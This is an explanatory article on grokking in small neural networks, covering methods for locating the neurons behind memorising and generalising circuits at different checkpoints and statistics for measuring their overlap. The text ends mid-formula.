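# Comparing the neurons active in different training phases to test whether one circuit grows into another

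## What question is the comparison of neurons meant to answer?

A neural network can reach the same right answers in different ways at different points in its training. In the best-known case, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a method that also works on new ones. Researchers have offered two main explanations for the origin of the later method. It may form out of the earlier one, as training merges and simplifies the stored answers, or it may develop separately in the same network and eventually take over. One way to choose between these explanations is to find the neurons that produce the behaviour before and after the change and count how many are the same.

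A neuron is one hidden unit of a neural network. It multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and passes on a single number, its activation. Training uses gradient descent to change the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment of training, which lets researchers examine the network as it was then. A circuit is the set of parts, and the connections between them, that together compute a given behaviour. The parts can be neurons or larger components, such as the attention heads that move information between positions in the input.

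### A network that learns to add

The standard example is addition modulo 113, in which you add two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task. Their main network had a single layer with 512 neurons. They trained it repeatedly on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, roughly 3,800 pairs, and kept the rest for testing.

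Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low and approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). When a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, this is called grokking. The memorising circuit consists of the parts of the network that produce right answers only on training examples, and the generalising circuit consists of the parts that also produce right answers on unseen examples.

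Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising circuit turns each input number into a position on a circle, represented by sines and cosines at a few frequencies *w*. It combines the two positions with the identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). For every candidate answer *c*, it produces a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer. The network adds these scores over five frequencies, so that the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Most of the neurons work at a single frequency, which makes individual neurons a more sensible unit of comparison here than in a network where every neuron contributes to many different computations.

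Much less is known about the memorisation side of the comparison. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) admitted in an earlier write-up of the same project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, that they did not understand how the network implements memorisation.

The sudden jump in test accuracy also hides a gradual process. Nanda and colleagues removed either the five key frequencies or everything except them at successive checkpoints, and the resulting losses changed smoothly well before test accuracy moved. They divided training into memorisation, a period in which the generalising circuit forms, and a final cleanup in which the remains of memorisation disappear and test accuracy jumps. For a long stretch, then, the network contains both a working memorising circuit and a growing generalising one, but their coexistence does not show whether they use the same neurons.

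### The compression account

On the compression account, the later circuit forms by merging and simplifying the parts of the earlier one. Pope (2022) argued for this account in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, based on how gradient descent reinforces circuits. Each training example pushes the weights towards whatever helps with that example. A shallow circuit that handles one example is reinforced only when that example comes up, and training on all the others tends to weaken it. A circuit that handles many examples is reinforced by each of them, so it should become dominant over time.

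Pope's toy case has two attention heads, each of which stores the answer to one input. A single head that stored both answers would be reinforced twice as often. Neither arrangement would get an unseen input right, and Pope was explicit that by "general" he meant only the number of training examples a circuit handles. In his account, circuits generalise to new data later, when they can fit in more answers only by modelling the rule behind them. In multiplication modulo *p*, for example, ordinary multiplication is correct when the product is smaller than *p*, and ordinary multiplication followed by one subtraction of *p* is correct when the product is at least *p* but less than 2*p*. Pope supposed that midway through grokking a network holds several such partial rules, which finally combine into a circuit that first computes how many times to subtract *p*. He thought the spikes in published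 loss curves were the moments when circuits merged, though he could not say why merging should make the loss jump.

A reader's comment in the online discussion that followed the reverse-engineering of the addition network applied a similar idea to single neurons. If only one neuron in a layer can fire for each input, the layer can only be a lookup table, with one neuron per stored example. If two can fire at once, each neuron can serve two examples, and half as many neurons are enough. Any algorithm is equivalent to many bulky lookup tables that give the same answers, so training only has to find one of those tables and then gradually remove its redundancy. The commenter thought this unsurprising, since weights change in small steps and the network must pass smoothly from one solution to the other. The change is indeed smooth, but that doesn't show that one solution grows into the other,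 because strength can also pass smoothly from one group of neurons to a quite different group.

Pope's post is also unclear about whether the later circuit reuses parts of the earlier ones. In some passages shallow circuits "combine", which suggests that their parts survive in the product. In others a partly built general circuit contributes a small share of each prediction from early on, improves, and then replaces many shallow circuits at once. This is hard to distinguish from a takeover. The toy case doesn't settle which head ends up doing the combined job, or whether it is either of the original two. Anyone testing the compression account on neurons has to read it in its stronger form, as a claim that the later circuit is made largely from parts of the earlier one.

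### The parallel-circuit account

Pope was arguing against a summary of grokking by Rohin Shah, who replied in the comments under Pope's post. In Shah's account, the memorising solution is complicated, and training never fully strengthens it because only one example reinforces each memorised answer. It might give the right answer a probability of 0.95. Gradient descent then drifts among such solutions until it reaches the generalising one, which is simple enough for training to raise that probability to 0.99 quickly.

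The generalising circuit thus arises more or less from scratch. Pope counted this against the story, since complex structures usually grow out of simpler predecessors, as they do in evolution. Shah counted it in favour because most networks do not show grokking, so its explanation should not apply to them. He granted that shallow circuits probably do combine into general ones ordinarily, but he thought modular arithmetic was different because it may allow only two solutions, memorisation and the true rule, with no slightly more general circuit in between for the shallow ones to merge into.

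They also tried to settle the matter by looking at training curves. Pope pointed out that in the original grokking plot, validation accuracy started to rise near step 30,000 and levelled off only near step 800,000. The rise took about three quarters of the run and looks sudden only because the axis is logarithmic. A network that had stumbled on the complete solution should have switched much faster. Shah replied that gradients are tiny after memorisation, so any change would be slow, and predicted that a far larger learning rate (the size of each training step) would speed up the rest of grokking in proportion. Tom Lieberum tried it, and a tenfold increase cut the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from generalising at all, while a fiftyfold increase helped. When Lieberum moved to modular division, a fivefold increase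 made after grokking had begun destroyed the progress. Shah withdrew the prediction. Pope doubted that faster convergence would have favoured either story anyway, and he was probably right, because a learning curve shows how quickly the answers improve but very little about which parts of the network produce them.

Nanda and Lieberum found steady progress towards the generalising circuit well before test performance improved, which they took to rule out drifting, in the sense of a random walk among equally good solutions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) kept the idea of two distinct circuits and developed it into a quantitative theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. That paper is the main source of the parallel-circuit account, in which the two circuits develop separately in one network and the later one takes over.

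The theory starts from two families of circuits, memorising and generalising, that both do well on the training data. A network's raw score for each possible answer is called a logit, and the more the logit of the right answer exceeds the others, the more confident the network is. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for all the weights together, ‖θ‖ is their overall size or norm, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the prediction loss, which pushes the weights up, and the penalty pushes them down. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm. Suppose that two circuits both give the right answer a logit of 10, one with a norm of 20 and the other with a norm of 10. Moving strength from the costly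 circuit to the cheap one leaves the network just as confident and reduces the penalty. If the generalising circuit is the cheaper one but takes longer to learn, the network memorises first, and weight decay then shifts its parameter norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

The generalising circuit should be more efficient on a large enough dataset, because a memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new training example, whereas a circuit that computes the rule already covers it. As the dataset grows, the generalising circuit's efficiency should therefore stay constant while the memorising circuit's falls, and the two should be equal at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that has already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on a dataset well below the critical size. It did,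 with a sharp threshold and a final test accuracy that did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also predicted that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

These are good predictions, and the theory deserves credit because its proponents made them in advance, but none of them concerns shared neurons. To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained one group of networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and another on datasets large enough to yield almost pure generalisation, so the two circuits never had to be in the same network. The small simulation that illustrates the theory assumes that the circuits are separate. It represents them as two fixed lookup tables, and training adjusts only how strongly each one counts towards the output. A generalising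 circuit that had grown out of the memorising one, neuron by neuron, could still be the more efficient of the two, and its efficiency could still be independent of the dataset's size.

The theory does conflict with Pope's on one point. Varma and colleagues write that their explanation relies on there being no circuits between the memorising and generalising clusters, whereas Pope's gradual merging requires a series of them. Some of their own runs paused at several plateaus before generalising fully. They suspected that training was strengthening a new, more efficient generalising circuit at each step, which would mean there were several circuits within the generalising family, but they did not examine the networks' internals to check. As evidence that the generalising circuit grows separately, they cite the reverse-engineering of modular addition and work by Merrill and colleagues, who found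 a sparse subnetwork that grows as a network groks a different task.

In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation between two researchers, Kaarel and Dmitry agreed that the efficiency explanation looks largely correct for modular addition, but Kaarel wanted to better understand how several circuits can operate more or less independently in one network and each contribute to the output. One reader suggested that memorisation might occupy an orthogonal subspace of the weights, meaning a set of directions of change at right angles to those that build the generalising circuit. This would be enough to keep the two circuits from interfering, but they could still share every neuron. For example, with two weights, the change "raise both" is at right angles to the change "raise one and lower the other", and each change involves both weights.

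The other weakness is that the explanation relies on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself tends to produce small weights, which would have a similar effect. In the experiments Dmitry described, efficiently designed addition networks often generalised immediately without an explicit penalty on large weights.

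By 2026 circuit efficiency was one of several established accounts of grokking. Song and Ye's *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, lists it beside the theory that networks first fit their data with little change to their internal features and only later rework them. The paper adds that the speeds of memorisation and generalisation both depend on the number of parameters, and that grokking appears near the size at which the two speeds cross. Song and Ye estimated the speed of memorisation on random labels and the speed of generalisation on the real task. These estimates again come from separate training runs, so the question of shared neurons remains as open as it was in 2023.

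### Reuse, and two meanings of compression

Other accounts are possible besides these two. Nanda and Lieberum describe a path on which training "interpolates" between the memorising and the generalising solution. A network under pressure to memorise with smaller weights benefits from any regularity in the data. If it encodes the fact that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*, it needs to store only half as many answers. Later, when the general method works well enough, training deletes the remaining stored answers. A reader of the post distinguished two possibilities: regularities might make the stored answers more and more compact until they turn into an algorithm, or the algorithm might be independent of the stored answers and make them redundant. Nanda answered with a guess about how memorisation works that he said he had not properly tested.

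The later circuit might also reuse the earlier one, keeping some parts and adding or changing others. For example, the neurons that treat *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* alike might stay active and contribute to the final algorithm, while the others drop out and new ones join. This intermediate case seems at least as likely as either pure case, so the question becomes how much of the earlier circuit the later one keeps.

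Researchers use the word "compression" for two different claims, which causes a good deal of confusion. One is that the network as a whole becomes simpler when it generalises. The evidence for this is fairly direct. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured a network's complexity by how small a file its weights could be compressed into. Weights contain a lot of random noise from initialisation and training, which does not compress, so the researchers first coarsened the weights by rounding them and replacing their matrices with simpler approximations. They looked for the coarsest version whose training loss stayed within a set distance of the original's, then compressed it with an ordinary program such as gzip. The size of the resulting file is an upper limit on the network's complexity, and the coarsening made this limit 30 to 40 times tighter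 than plain compression of the weights.

In networks trained with regularisation, such as weight decay, complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. In networks without it, complexity rose and stayed high, and the network never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues still found the rise and fall when they changed how much distortion they allowed. Other work also treats complexity as a property of the whole network. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) proposes measuring it by the smallest number of linear mappings that could simulate the network. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that several indirect measures of complexity drop together as networks learn modular arithmetic. It presents its proposed mechanism as a hypothesis, not a proof about training.

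Both accounts of grokking are consistent with this fall. The file could shrink because stored answers merge into a rule, or because a separate circuit takes over and weight decay then erases the large table of stored answers, leaving a small algorithm. A single number for the whole network therefore can't show which of these happened.

The other claim, which is unique to the compression account, is that the later circuit is made from the earlier one's parts. Evidence for simplification doesn't bear on this claim unless someone also shows where the simpler circuit's parts came from.

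### From the question to a test

Pope suggested two experiments that come close to testing whether one circuit grows into another. Both use saliency, a score of how much a neuron contributes to a given output. The first would record these scores throughout training to see whether a small group of neurons becomes important for many outputs at once. The second would delete the *k* most salient neurons at each epoch to see whether the damage grows as training goes on. Either result would show that the behaviour had become concentrated in fewer, more general parts. Pope acknowledged that neither would explain why gradient descent had favoured those parts. It would also be hard to decide between the accounts from these results, because a generalising circuit that had developed separately would be important for many inputs too, and deleting it would do more damage as it took over.

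Both experiments measure how many neurons matter at each epoch, but not whether they are the same neurons as before. The comparison discussed here tracks which neurons matter. In the addition network, it would use one checkpoint from the period when training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is still low, and another from after test accuracy has risen. The researcher would use a chosen method to identify which of the 512 neurons are responsible for the right answers at each checkpoint, then measure how much the two sets overlap.

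## How are the neurons that carry a behaviour found at each stage?

To compare neurons across training, a researcher needs a method and a threshold for deciding which neurons carry the behaviour at each checkpoint. The neurons chosen at a checkpoint are its selected set. Two reasonable rules for choosing them can give very different selected sets for the same network, often because a neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer.

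### Active neurons and neurons the output depends on

A hidden layer passes on a weighted sum of its neurons' activations,

layer output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ,

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and vᵢ is the list of its outgoing weights. A neuron's contribution is therefore the product of the two. Suppose that neuron A in the addition network fires on 95% of inputs with an activation of 4, but none of its outgoing weights to the candidate answers is above 0.001. It adds at most 0.004 to any logit, which is negligible. Neuron B fires on only 5% of inputs, with an activation of 2, but it has an outgoing weight of 3 to the right answer and so adds 6 to that answer's logit. The network depends on B, although A is active 19 times as often.

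Treating every active neuron as one the behaviour depends on tends to overstate the overlap between stages. If a new circuit takes over and training shrinks the outgoing weights of the old neurons, those neurons may keep firing for some time. A researcher who recorded only activity would count them as shared by both stages, even though the model's later answers no longer depend on them.

### Ranking by activity or by weight size

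The cheapest rules rank neurons by how strongly or how often they fire:

mean activation = average of |hᵢ(x)| over the inputs x

firing frequency = share of inputs x for which hᵢ(x) > 0

Running each input through the network once gives both numbers for every neuron, but they measure only the neuron's response to the inputs and ignore its outgoing weights. Multiplying by those weights fixes this and takes almost no extra computation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which presents a method for editing facts in language models, scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the combined weight that links it to the right answer at the output. This score ranks B above A. However, it covers only the direct path to the output, so it misses any effect the neuron has through later layers. It is also high for a neuron that raises every answer's logit equally, even though such a neuron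 doesn't change any prediction.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, ranked neurons by their incoming weights. Their network had 1,000 hidden neurons and learned sparse parity, a task in which the answer is the product of three particular inputs out of 40, each of them +1 or −1. They removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first and kept the smallest number *k* for which

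fₖ(x) = f(x) for every x in X,

where f is the full network's prediction, fₖ is the prediction with only the top *k* neurons left, and X is a stated set of inputs. The cost is one pass through X for each *k* tried. The rule measures how many of the top-ranked neurons are enough, on their own, to keep every prediction on X.

This ranking also ignores outgoing weights, so a neuron like A stays in the set if its incoming weights are large. In networks like theirs, where a neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten moves it up the ranking without changing any prediction. Weight decay discourages such imbalances because they make the weights larger overall, but at an early checkpoint it has had less time to remove them. The condition is also strict, since a changed prediction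 on a single input brings more neurons into the set.

### Ablation and its gradient approximation

Ablation tests dependence more directly. The researcher replaces one neuron's activation with another value rᵢ and records how much the loss L rises, averaged over the inputs:

Δᵢ = L(with hᵢ replaced by rᵢ) − L(unchanged)

The replacement value can be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the last option as three runs: one on the original input, one on an altered input that lacks the information the task needs, and one in which a single activation is swapped between the first two.

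Ablation is practical in the addition network, where testing 512 neurons on about 3,800 training pairs takes roughly two million evaluations. It takes far more computation in large language models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons, each needing its own pass through the data. The score measures the effect of removing one neuron while the others stay in place. It therefore misses neurons that duplicate each other, because the network can lose either one without harm.

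A cumulative search partly solves this problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an algorithm called ACDC on five language models. It selects connections between attention heads and whole layers of neurons, not individual neurons, and it removes a connection *e* from the current circuit C if

KL(full network ‖ C without e) < τ,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and τ is a threshold. Each decision takes into account what the search has already removed. This is slow, and the extractions took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors. When several connections are interchangeable, small differences in the inputs can determine which of them survives.

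The cheap alternative estimates the effect of ablation from a gradient:

Δᵢ ≈ (rᵢ − hᵢ) × ∂L/∂hᵢ

This estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the loss. Once the replacement values are known, one forward and backward pass per input gives the slopes for all neurons. The estimate is inaccurate where the loss does not change linearly with the activation. For example, if an output equals the smaller of 1 and h, and h is 2, setting h to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the estimated change is zero because the slope at h = 2 is zero. This is a serious problem for comparing the two checkpoints, because the training loss is close to zero at both and its slopes are tiny. Measuring the correct answer's logit instead of the loss avoids at least this cause of small slopes.

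Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope along the path from zero to the actual activation. With P as the probability of the right answer,

scoreᵢ = hᵢ × average of ∂P/∂hᵢ at αhᵢ, as α goes from 0 to 1.

In the small example, with the output in place of P, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true effect. If you vary one neuron at a time, the score always equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero. Varying many neurons together saves time but makes the score an approximation again.

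Connections that score highly on their own may not form a working circuit, because they do not necessarily join up into a path from input to output. Bayat Makou and colleagues built circuits from the connections with the highest integrated-gradient scores and matched them in size to ACDC's. In models with more than 160 million parameters, these circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's.

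### Learned masks

A learned mask selects neurons as a group. Each neuron gets a value mᵢ between 0 and 1, which mixes its real activation with its average activation āᵢ to give mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)āᵢ. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise, in the simplest version,

KL(full network ‖ masked network) + λ × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the mask values towards zero. A threshold on each value then determines whether the neuron is kept or dropped. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, used a version of this method on BERT, a language model they trained to classify pairs of sentences. Their masks covered attention heads and whole layers of neurons.

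Masks also work well on single neurons. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared five ways of finding the neurons behind a memorised text: activations, ablation to zero, integrated gradients and two kinds of learned mask. A mask method called Hard Concrete did best in both of the paper's tests. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in the language model Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the memorised text on average.

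The main drawback is that every mask needs its own training run. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, used 1,000 to 4,000 steps for Hard Concrete and 16 for integrated gradients.

A mask can show whether a set of neurons is sufficient as a group, but not whether it is the only such set or behaves like the full network on other inputs. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks with 12 random seeds, each keeping half of BERT's parts. All the subnetworks came within 3% of BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one type of sentence designed to defeat shortcuts.

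### Signatures of function

If researchers already know what the later circuit computes, they can look for its signature in the weights. The known solution to modular addition uses waves, so a neuron that belongs to it should have weights that rise and fall regularly across the possible input numbers. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, measured this with the inverse participation ratio (IPR). A Fourier transform splits a neuron's *p* weights into waves of strength c₁ to cₚ, where *p* is the modulus, and then

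IPR = (c₁⁴ + c₂⁴ + … + cₚ⁴) / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₚ²)².

The IPR is 1 if all the strength is in one component, 0.5 if two components share it equally, and 1/*p* if it is spread evenly over all of them, which is about 0.01 for addition modulo 97. Each neuron in the network had three lists of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the possible answers, and its score was the average of the three IPRs.

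This method takes very little compute because it needs neither inputs nor ablation. Doshi and colleagues checked it on a network that had learned addition while memorising deliberately wrong labels. When they removed the neurons with the lowest IPR first, accuracy on the wrong labels fell and test accuracy stayed high. Removing those with the highest IPR first had the opposite effect.

The IPR measures the shape of a neuron's weights, not their size. Multiplying all of the weights by 0.001 leaves the score unchanged, so a neuron with no practical influence can still score like a perfect member of the generalising circuit. A low IPR shows only that a neuron isn't periodic. At an early checkpoint this is true of idle neurons as well as memorising ones, so finding the memorising circuit still requires a method that measures effects on the output.

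### What has to stay the same between checkpoints

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices that determine which circuit an analysis returns: the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of replacement inputs, the output metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the size of the parts. If any of these differs between checkpoints, the analysis can select a different set even if the circuit hasn't changed.

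The output metric needs to be chosen carefully because the same metric can behave differently at the two stages. If the average loss is 0.01 at the early checkpoint and 0.0001 at the late one, a rule that selects every neuron whose removal adds 0.005 to the loss requires a 50% rise early and a fiftyfold rise late. Using accuracy avoids this problem but misses neurons that only make the network more confident. With KL divergence from the full network, a set of neurons can score well by reproducing the network's mistakes as well as its right answers.

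One common way to decide how many neurons to keep is to take a fixed percentage of each layer, as Chang and colleagues did. This makes the selected sets equal in size, but the number may suit neither stage. If memorisation depends on 400 of the 512 neurons and generalisation on 60, keeping 60 leaves out most of the memorising circuit, while keeping 400 adds 340 irrelevant neurons to the generalising one.

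The alternative is to keep the smallest faithful set of neurons, where faithfulness is how closely the set, running alone, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Merrill and colleagues required identical predictions. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned each checkpoint in steps of 5% and took the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within 3% of the full model's. Keeping the smallest faithful set suits a comparison between phases better, because the circuit's size may also change. However, the sets then differ in size, which affects any measure of their overlap.

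The faithfulness standard must also stay fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one threshold per model on a neutral set of inputs and used it for every condition they compared. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three, so tuning the threshold separately at each checkpoint could easily create a difference between checkpoints.

### Training examples early, test examples late

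Using training examples to find the memorising circuit and test examples to find the generalising circuit changes the inputs and the checkpoint at the same time.

| | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Right answers, from memorisation | Mostly wrong answers |
| Late checkpoint | Right answers, possibly from both circuits | Right answers, from the generalising circuit |

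An easy mistake is to compare diagonally across this table, scoring the early network on training examples and the late network on test examples. Suppose the late network still uses some old memorising neurons on its training examples. Scoring it on test examples would leave them out, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network no longer used them.

Different inputs can give very different sets of neurons even when the weights do not change. In *Capability Localization*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several datasets to locate neurons in one fixed language model. The sets from two collections of maths problems overlapped by 92%, but those from maths problems and computer code overlapped by only 15%. These are different tasks, so this is an extreme case. Bhaskar and colleagues' results are closer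 to the comparison between phases. Across the same checkpoints, the smallest faithful subnetwork stayed about the same size on ordinary sentences but grew sharply on the harder ones as BERT learned to generalise. Using ordinary sentences early and harder ones late would have mixed these two patterns.

The neurons found at the early and late checkpoints should be compared using the same kind of example. Training examples are the better choice because the network answers them correctly at both checkpoints, whereas the early network gives few correct answers to explain on test examples. Using only training data, Merrill and colleagues could track how their selected set of neurons shrank. Scoring the late checkpoint on both kinds of example is also useful, since any difference between the two resulting sets must come from the inputs or from noise in the method.

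### Are the located neurons reproducible?

Huang and colleagues tested this for individual facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They took 1,000 facts and had another model reword each one four times, so that "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" became "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". In what they call a fidelity test, they located each fact once per wording and compared the results. A method that selects neurons by integrated gradients found about 15 per prompt, and the sets for different wordings overlapped by only 37.3%. For a method that selects whole layers the figure was 32.7%, and for one that selects chains of connected parts it was 7.2%. (Their introduction assigns the percentages differently and gives 27.5% for the neuron method. The figures here are from their results section and summary table.)

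Their reliability test compared the located neurons with the same number of random ones. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered it in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. Huang and colleagues concluded that individual facts cannot be localised. That conclusion is too strong, because the test counts only the direction of each change, and the located neurons may have caused much larger drops. The test does show that an ablation result means little without a comparison with random neurons.

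Averaging the scores over a whole dataset made the sets far more repeatable. The researchers split each dataset in two and used each half to select the neurons whose scores were furthest from the mean. For school maths problems in Llama2-7B, the two sets overlapped by 96.4%. Overlap generally rose with the number of examples. Switching off the neurons selected for an emotion-classification task cut the same model's accuracy from 17.6% to 3.4%, whereas switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

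Finding the same neurons repeatedly doesn't prove that they form a working circuit. In the neuron-removal test, Llama2-7B got none of the maths problems right even before any neurons were removed. The scores depend on the probability of the right answer, which a neuron can raise or lower even if the model never chooses that answer.

Studies of connections between larger parts report lower repeatability. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search three times on freshly drawn inputs of the same kind. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across the five models, but the circuits still appeared to perform the same computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran 330 analyses of one task, varying several settings at once. Of the 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2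 small, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Selection is still more consistent than chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports an instability of 0.27 for circuits of a fixed size, compared with 0.42 for random sets.

Some of this noise is avoidable. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 128. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a modified gradient method that finds circuits that vary less when the data is resampled and are similarly faithful. The procedure in *Certified Circuits* (2026), also for image models, gave an average overlap of 0.97 over 40 random seeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, which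 raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Researchers can do the same with neurons at each checkpoint.

Repeating an analysis can't reveal a mistake that the method makes every time, so Chang and colleagues tested methods on a case where they already knew the answer. They took sentences that a model had never seen. For each one, they trained only the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons until the model had memorised it, then measured how many of those neurons each method found. Researchers could run the same test at an early and a late checkpoint to find out whether their method works equally well at both.

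## How is overlap measured, and how much would chance produce?

The number of neurons that two selected sets share is easy to count but harder to interpret. Whether it is high or low depends on the sizes of the sets and on how much overlap there would be if the circuits were unrelated, or if the circuit had not changed between phases.

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons. At an early checkpoint, while the network is still memorising, 400 of them produce the behaviour, and at a late checkpoint only 8 do. These numbers are invented, but both main accounts of grokking allow the late set to be much smaller than the early one.

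### The Jaccard index and containment

If E is the early set and L is the late set, the two usual measures are

Jaccard index = (neurons in both E and L) / (neurons in E or L or both)

containment = (neurons in both E and L) / (neurons in the smaller set).

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses both the Jaccard index and containment to compare the weights that a network needs for different tasks, under the names "intersection over union" and "intersection over minimum". Both measures are 0 when the sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical. They differ most when a small set lies entirely inside a large one. If all 8 late neurons are among the 400 early ones, containment is 8/8 = 1, but the Jaccard index is only 8/400 = 0.02. Containment is the right measure here because a researcher could easily mistake a Jaccard index of 0.02 for evidence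 of replacement, when it is the highest value possible for sets of these sizes and means complete inheritance.

The Jaccard index cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues found that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits the index to about 0.26 over the whole network. They partly attributed the low overlap to this difference in size.

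Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when comparing neurons across checkpoints. Their paper, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studies how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". In Pythia-1b, they selected 555 neurons at training step 2,000 and 83 at step 5,000, and 70 neurons were in both sets. They divided the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives a containment of 0.84. The Jaccard index for the same sets is 0.12.

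Jaccard index and containment differ even for sets of equal size, where a Jaccard index of J corresponds to a containment of 2J/(1 + J). For three similar operations on strings, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports Jaccard values of 0.36 to 0.42 and containment of about 0.60. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires checking which measure each study used.

The Jaccard index is appropriate for comparing two circuits as wholes when the sets are of similar size. Containment is better for testing whether a small later circuit came from a larger earlier one, but it isn't affected by how many early neurons the network has dropped. In the example, it would be 1 even though 392 of the 400 early neurons no longer matter. Researchers should therefore also report the size of each set and the number of shared neurons, so that readers can calculate either measure.

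### Rank correlation

Both measures require a threshold for deciding which neurons belong in each set. Rank correlation avoids this by comparing the importance scores of all the neurons. The usual version, Spearman's, ranks the neurons by score at each checkpoint. If dᵢ is the difference between neuron *i*'s two ranks and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the order is the same at both checkpoints, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. This works well when many neurons contribute to varying degrees, with no natural cut-off. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to compare how often each attention head in BERT appeared in two groups of subnetworks, one pruned more heavily than the other, and found a correlation of 0.82.

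Rank correlation works badly in the 1,000-neuron example because the 992 neurons that don't matter at the late checkpoint dominate the result. If the 8 late neurons were also the 8 most important early ones, and noise determined the late ranks of all the others, the correlation would be only about 0.02, even though the late circuit had come entirely from the top of the early ranking.

Circuits can also have low overlap even when the scores used to select them are fairly highly correlated. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two gradient-based methods to score the attention heads and whole layers of neurons in several language models. In two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods' scores had correlations of 0.39 to 0.61, but the resulting circuits had Jaccard values of only 0.15 to 0.45.

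### The chance baseline

If the late set were a random draw from the whole network, the expected number of shared neurons would be

(size of E × size of L) / (number of neurons) = 400 × 8 / 1,000 = 3.2.

The expected containment is therefore 0.4, the early set's share of the network. Selecting more early neurons raises this figure, and if the early set included every neuron, containment would be 1 regardless of what happened during training.

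The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly *k* neurons:

P(k) = C(400, k) × C(600, 8 − k) / C(1000, 8),

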